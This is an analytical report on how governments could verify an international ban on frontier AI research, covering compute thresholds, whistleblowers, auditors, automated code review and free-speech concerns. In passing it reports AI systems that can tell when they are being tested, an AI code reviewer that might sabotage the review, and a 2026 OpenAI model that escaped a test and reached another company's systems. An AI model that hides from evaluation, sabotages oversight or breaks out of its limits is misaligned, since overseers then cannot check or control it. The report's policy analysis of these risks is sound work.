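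Article IX requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and explains the rules to them. The agency must also punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The draft lets each country set its own penalties, as long as they are proportionate and heavy enough to deter. This freedom should make the agreement easier to sign, but researchers might move to the member with the lightest penalties. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

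They also point to a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A research ban would put many AI researchers out of work. Paying them to do other work would make joining a secret project less attractive and give officials a reason to stay in contact with them.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in selected organisations. An earlier version of *Article IX* would also have let officials monitor researchers' "whereabouts", but the later draft mentions only their employment status.

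### Four days' work for eight chips

Small experiments have produced many of the improvements that a ban would need to stop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used to train two openly available systems, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much hardware and computation the published experiments for each one used. About half the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s. About half, though not necessarily the same ones, needed no more than roughly 10²¹ FLOP of computation.

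Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take just under four days to reach 10²¹ FLOP. Both the chip count and the FLOP total are below the draft's reporting thresholds, so a researcher could do many of these experiments without breaking any of the computing rules. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which the same eight chips could perform in about three and a half hours.

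These figures are too low in one respect, because researchers rarely publish their failures. If every success followed ten failed experiments of the same size, the eight chips would need 40 days instead of four, which is still practical for a secret project. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more efficiently than the well-equipped laboratories in the study did.

Methods that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a violator trying to improve on the best systems would eventually have to test ideas on a bigger cluster, which is easier to find. Barnett found that the computation used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the draft's limit for an entire training run. But a quarter of the 36 innovations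 needed almost no computation, and a ban on large experiments would give researchers a reason to look for more like them.

### How much research would continue

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the most detailed study of how governments could verify compliance with such a ban. It leaves open exactly which research they should forbid. Scher is also the first author of the draft agreement, and Barnett is a co-author, so the main evidence on whether the ban could work comes from people who want it.

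Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. The draft's underlying counts include about 2,700 names on the published lists of contributors to six leading systems, and an estimate by Scher and colleagues of around 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the computing budget for a frontier system. An agency could know 5,000 researchers by name, but not the tens of millions of people who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI and might contribute to some new approach.

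Scher expects that total effort would fall to about 1–10% of its previous level if governments made this research a crime, because investors would withdraw, the work would become stigmatized, and most people obey the law. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible. The only research he cites for it is Nagin's review of deterrence, which is mostly about ordinary crime and gives no estimate for scientists.

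Even the pessimistic end of the range would help a great deal if progress slowed in proportion to effort. Three years of better algorithms would cut the computing needed for a given ability by about 96% at the present rate, but by only about 28% with a tenth of the effort. To keep the same protection, governments would then have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to 11 or 12, rather than to less than one.

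However, progress would probably fall by a smaller proportion than research effort. When thousands of people work on similar problems, many duplicate each other's work, so removing nine in ten of them would prevent fewer than nine-tenths of the discoveries. The remaining effort might also include a well-funded government project with some of the best researchers.

### Finding covert projects

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and groups them by target. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Most of them have precedents, but nobody has tried them on a ban of this kind, so the evidence that they would work comes from other fields.

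He ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects as a result. It has paid over $2 billion since 2010, so those reports must have brought in roughly $7–20 billion. This is good evidence that insiders will report their employers if the reward is large and the law protects them.

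The main weakness is that a secret state project pays no fine that could fund a reward, so other governments would have to use their own money. Scher and colleagues left payments out of the draft because countries might see them as bribes to betray the state. Instead, the draft offers asylum and anonymous reporting channels, and cancels any contract that forbids disclosure. Extending asylum to families is sensible, since a scientist who is willing to flee may not be willing to leave children behind. But asylum only helps people who can reach a foreign embassy, and few of the 60,000 people in the Soviet biological weapons programme ever had that chance.

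Intelligence agencies could watch researchers and organisations already under suspicion, for example by tracing payments for chip rentals or noticing sudden hiring. They could also search for projects that nobody suspects. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have allowed countries to monitor each other with satellites and other technical means, and have forbidden interference with that monitoring. Intelligence agencies have a mixed record of assessing secret weapons programmes. Western agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme and wrongly believed that Iraq still had one. AI research should be even harder to find, since chips and data centres are its only conspicuous inputs and it may need few of them.

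Interviews are cheap and could begin at once. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. In Iraq, interviews helped inspectors test the government's declarations against other evidence, but they were much less useful alone. The draft would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. However, someone working on a secret government project is unlikely to reveal it while an official of that government is listening.

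If a tip or an interview identified a suspect, inspectors could search the person's files and computers under a warrant, perhaps issued by an international judge the host country had accepted. Scher thinks searches would often find evidence, because researchers need to write down their ideas and results. But as with a challenge inspection, a government must be willing to ask for the warrant.

Several of the other mechanisms would be useful mainly as supplements. The weaknesses of leadership statements and sting operations in this table are inferences, and the rest come from Scher:

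| Mechanism | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders order staff to report forbidden work | A CIA director's 1973 order to report activities outside the agency's charter | A leader who approved the secret project can make the same speech |
| Lie detection | Polygraph tests for all CIA and NSA staff | Scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening |
| Sting operations | Drug and terrorism investigations | They may tempt people who would not otherwise have broken the law |
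| Signed statements from several employees | Quarterly certification of company accounts by senior executives | A competent violator would simply lie |
| Advance registration of research plans | Ethics review of studies on people | It is hard to predict where research will lead |
| Tests for unexplained improvements in AI systems | Safety tests by outside evaluators | Inspectors cannot test a system they do not know about, and some systems can tell when they are being tested |

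### Auditors, code review and records

AI companies would still have lawful work under the ban, such as running existing systems for customers. Inspectors would therefore know where to find them and could ask for much more access than at a hidden site.

One proposal is to place full-time auditors inside the organisations most capable of breaking the ban. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, usually two at each. This shows that an industry can operate with inspectors permanently on site, but Scher cites no study of how many violations they catch. AI research is also harder to inspect than a reactor, which has valves and gauges to check. A researcher can work out a forbidden idea on paper or discuss it with a colleague, and an auditor may see nothing unusual. As with British embryo inspectors, familiarity could make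 auditors too trusting.

Automated code review could cover far more of the work. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report to inspectors only whether something might break the rules, so the company could keep most of its commercial secrets. Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, which shows that such a system can read code on a large scale, but this is not evidence that it can recognise a forbidden research idea.

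False alarms could also be a heavy burden. If a company made 10,000 changes to its code each week, even a 1% false-alarm rate would give human inspectors about 100 innocent changes a week to examine. Lowering the rate would reduce this work, but the system would probably miss more violations. Inspectors would also need to be sure that staff submitted all their code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Scher adds that the system might itself try to sabotage the review.

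Record-keeping is easier to introduce and less intrusive. Organisations would keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip use, and give inspectors whatever they asked for. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already declare relevant activities and show inspectors their records. Cases from other fields show that records can expose a violation when somebody compares them with an independent source, as the Sunshine Project did at Texas A&M and UN inspectors did with Iraq's purchases of growth medium. The weakness is that organisations write their own records. A digitally signed ledger could make entries difficult to change later, but an organisation could still leave one out.

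### Checking training on monitored chips

A secret team might use a small, undeclared cluster to discover a better way of training AI. To get the full benefit, the team or its government would need a large cluster, and most large clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore proposes that anyone training a system on monitored chips should first submit the code. Reviewers would check that every method in it was either known when the ban began or irrelevant to frontier AI. A new and useful method would be evidence of forbidden research. The draft agreement includes a similar measure, a list of approved methods for the medium-sized training runs it still allows.

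This is one of the most promising mechanisms because inspectors do not have to find the secret team, only guard the places where its discovery would be most valuable. It would also reduce the expected gain from small experiments, since researchers could not openly use what they found. However, Scher gives no precedent for it, and nobody has shown that reviewers could reliably recognise a new method disguised as an old one. It would not help against a government with a second secret data centre large enough for the training.

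Inspectors could also monitor how chips are used, without reading code, by measuring signals such as power use and memory traffic. Cloud computing companies do something similar to catch customers who mine cryptocurrency without permission. Mining has a fairly distinctive pattern, but a forbidden experiment may look like any other work on an AI chip. Scher expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research to be difficult to enforce this way, unless a ban covered all training.

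### When AI systems do the research

This approach relies on human experts being scarce. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, a covert project will need fewer of those experts. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Scher wrote in June that humans remained important, but expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years.

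Automation would weaken the methods that rely on people. If 50 people know about a project and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 92%. If AI systems replace all but five of them, the chance falls to 23%. The real chances would both be lower, because people on a secret project tend to stay silent for the same reasons. A small project is also easier to staff with loyal people, and it need not hire anyone whose disappearance from public research would attract attention.

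More of the evidence of a secret project would then come from its computing, because it would need chips to run the AI researchers as well as to test their ideas. It would also need a copy of a sufficiently capable system. Inspectors could apply classifiers to the work AI systems do on monitored chips, much as companies already look for customers trying to misuse their systems. Scher points out that people have fewer moral and legal objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

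Running an AI system takes relatively few chips, and smaller systems can run on ordinary consumer hardware. Monitoring would give strong assurance only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban.

Another option is to prevent systems capable of AI research from existing or spreading. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a new system's training data and require the finished system to score below a certain level on tests of research ability. But no test can yet establish the most an AI system can do. Companies could guard their existing systems more closely, though they probably could not keep out a determined state.

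The timing of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues thought that the AI systems of August 2025 were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence, which made monitoring easier. Each improvement in automated research since then has made that assumption less safe.

### Whistleblower laws and outside auditors today

Events in the United States in 2024 give some support to the hope that AI researchers would report violations of a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the company backed down after press coverage. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed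 an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, though most people in the industry did not sign.

Most American whistleblower protections for private employees cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped from a test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand. A research ban would narrow this gap, because the employee could report a crime instead of having to show that lawful work was dangerous.

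California's AI law protects people who warn about "catastrophic" risks, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of people it protects. The catastrophic-risk threshold would work badly for a research ban, because a technician might know that a colleague was testing a forbidden algorithm but have no idea whether it would ever hurt anyone.

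The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees from retaliation for reporting any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, but it offers no reward. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and the company says the two were unrelated.

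AI companies have also promised to admit outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported would include an external auditor for each company. *United States*, Tam's survey of American rules on frontier AI, describes the accord as part of a voluntary, industry-led approach. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

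These arrangements could help to establish resident auditors, since companies would learn to work with outsiders and the auditors would learn how AI laboratories operate. But a company that invites an evaluator can usually decide what the evaluator sees. An evaluator who tests a finished system for dangerous abilities also may not notice that the company used a new training method. An auditor for a research ban would need to see code, plans and experiments long before there was a system to test.

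Auditors also need to report to someone who can act. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce. Only that department could then try to stop the system, by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous system harder to stop. A research ban would need a faster procedure, because some of the experiments it would forbid can be finished in four days.

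No country has come close to passing such a ban. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes emerging support in both American parties for measures that include banning superintelligence, but predicts that divided government will make any new law uncertain. A ban on building superintelligence would also be narrower than a ban on research that might lead to it.

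### Vague definitions, free speech and repression

Critics can fairly object that researchers would not know what was illegal. Deciding whether a training method "materially" advances AI towards superintelligence requires a prediction, and experts disagree about what would lead there. A court struck down Arizona's ban on fetal tissue "experimentation" because that word was too vague, though it was arguably clearer than "materially". The draft addresses this problem by letting the Research Controls division rule on a proposal before the work begins. That would help honest researchers, as would a published list of permitted methods. But the division could also change the definitions, and governments would have to turn each change into national law before they could fairly prosecute anyone for breaking it.

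Some people who fear superintelligence also think the ban would stop research needed to make AI safe. A method that makes an AI system more reliable may also make it more capable, and safety researchers learn more from powerful systems than weak ones. These critics would prefer to keep developing AI cautiously and use it to help with safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems capable of helping might be impossible to control, so relying on them would be a gamble. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous those systems would be, which evidence on enforcement cannot settle.

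The ban on teaching and publishing would raise constitutional problems in the United States. American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy rule violates the right to free speech. AI research would be a harder case for the government, because far more people already understand it and much of it has harmless uses. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin with research funding and publication. Withholding public money is legally safer than restricting publication, but it would not bind private companies, which do most frontier research.

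Monitoring would also intrude on researchers' lives. Scher considers software that records their activity on work devices, and secure workplaces that ban phones. He suggests automated checks could protect privacy by passing only suspicious findings to a human. This is a reasonable safeguard for employees of a few large companies, who could resign if they disliked it. It is less convincing for people who left the field years ago, whom the draft would still let officials interview and track from job to job.

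The most serious danger is that governments would use these powers against their opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. They reply that superintelligence would be worse, because it might give permanent control to the handful of people who owned it. This reply is persuasive mainly to people who expect superintelligence soon. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, but that could equally be a reason not to give it more surveillance powers.

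They propose to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries at once. The mechanisms that Scher considers most useful for finding covert projects differ greatly in how much new power over people they give a government. Protecting whistleblowers gives it little, while gathering intelligence on researchers gives it a great deal. A country could therefore start with whistleblower protection and require a judge's approval for intelligence gathering. The draft offers asylum to people who report a violation, but not to a researcher whose government falsely accuses them of one.
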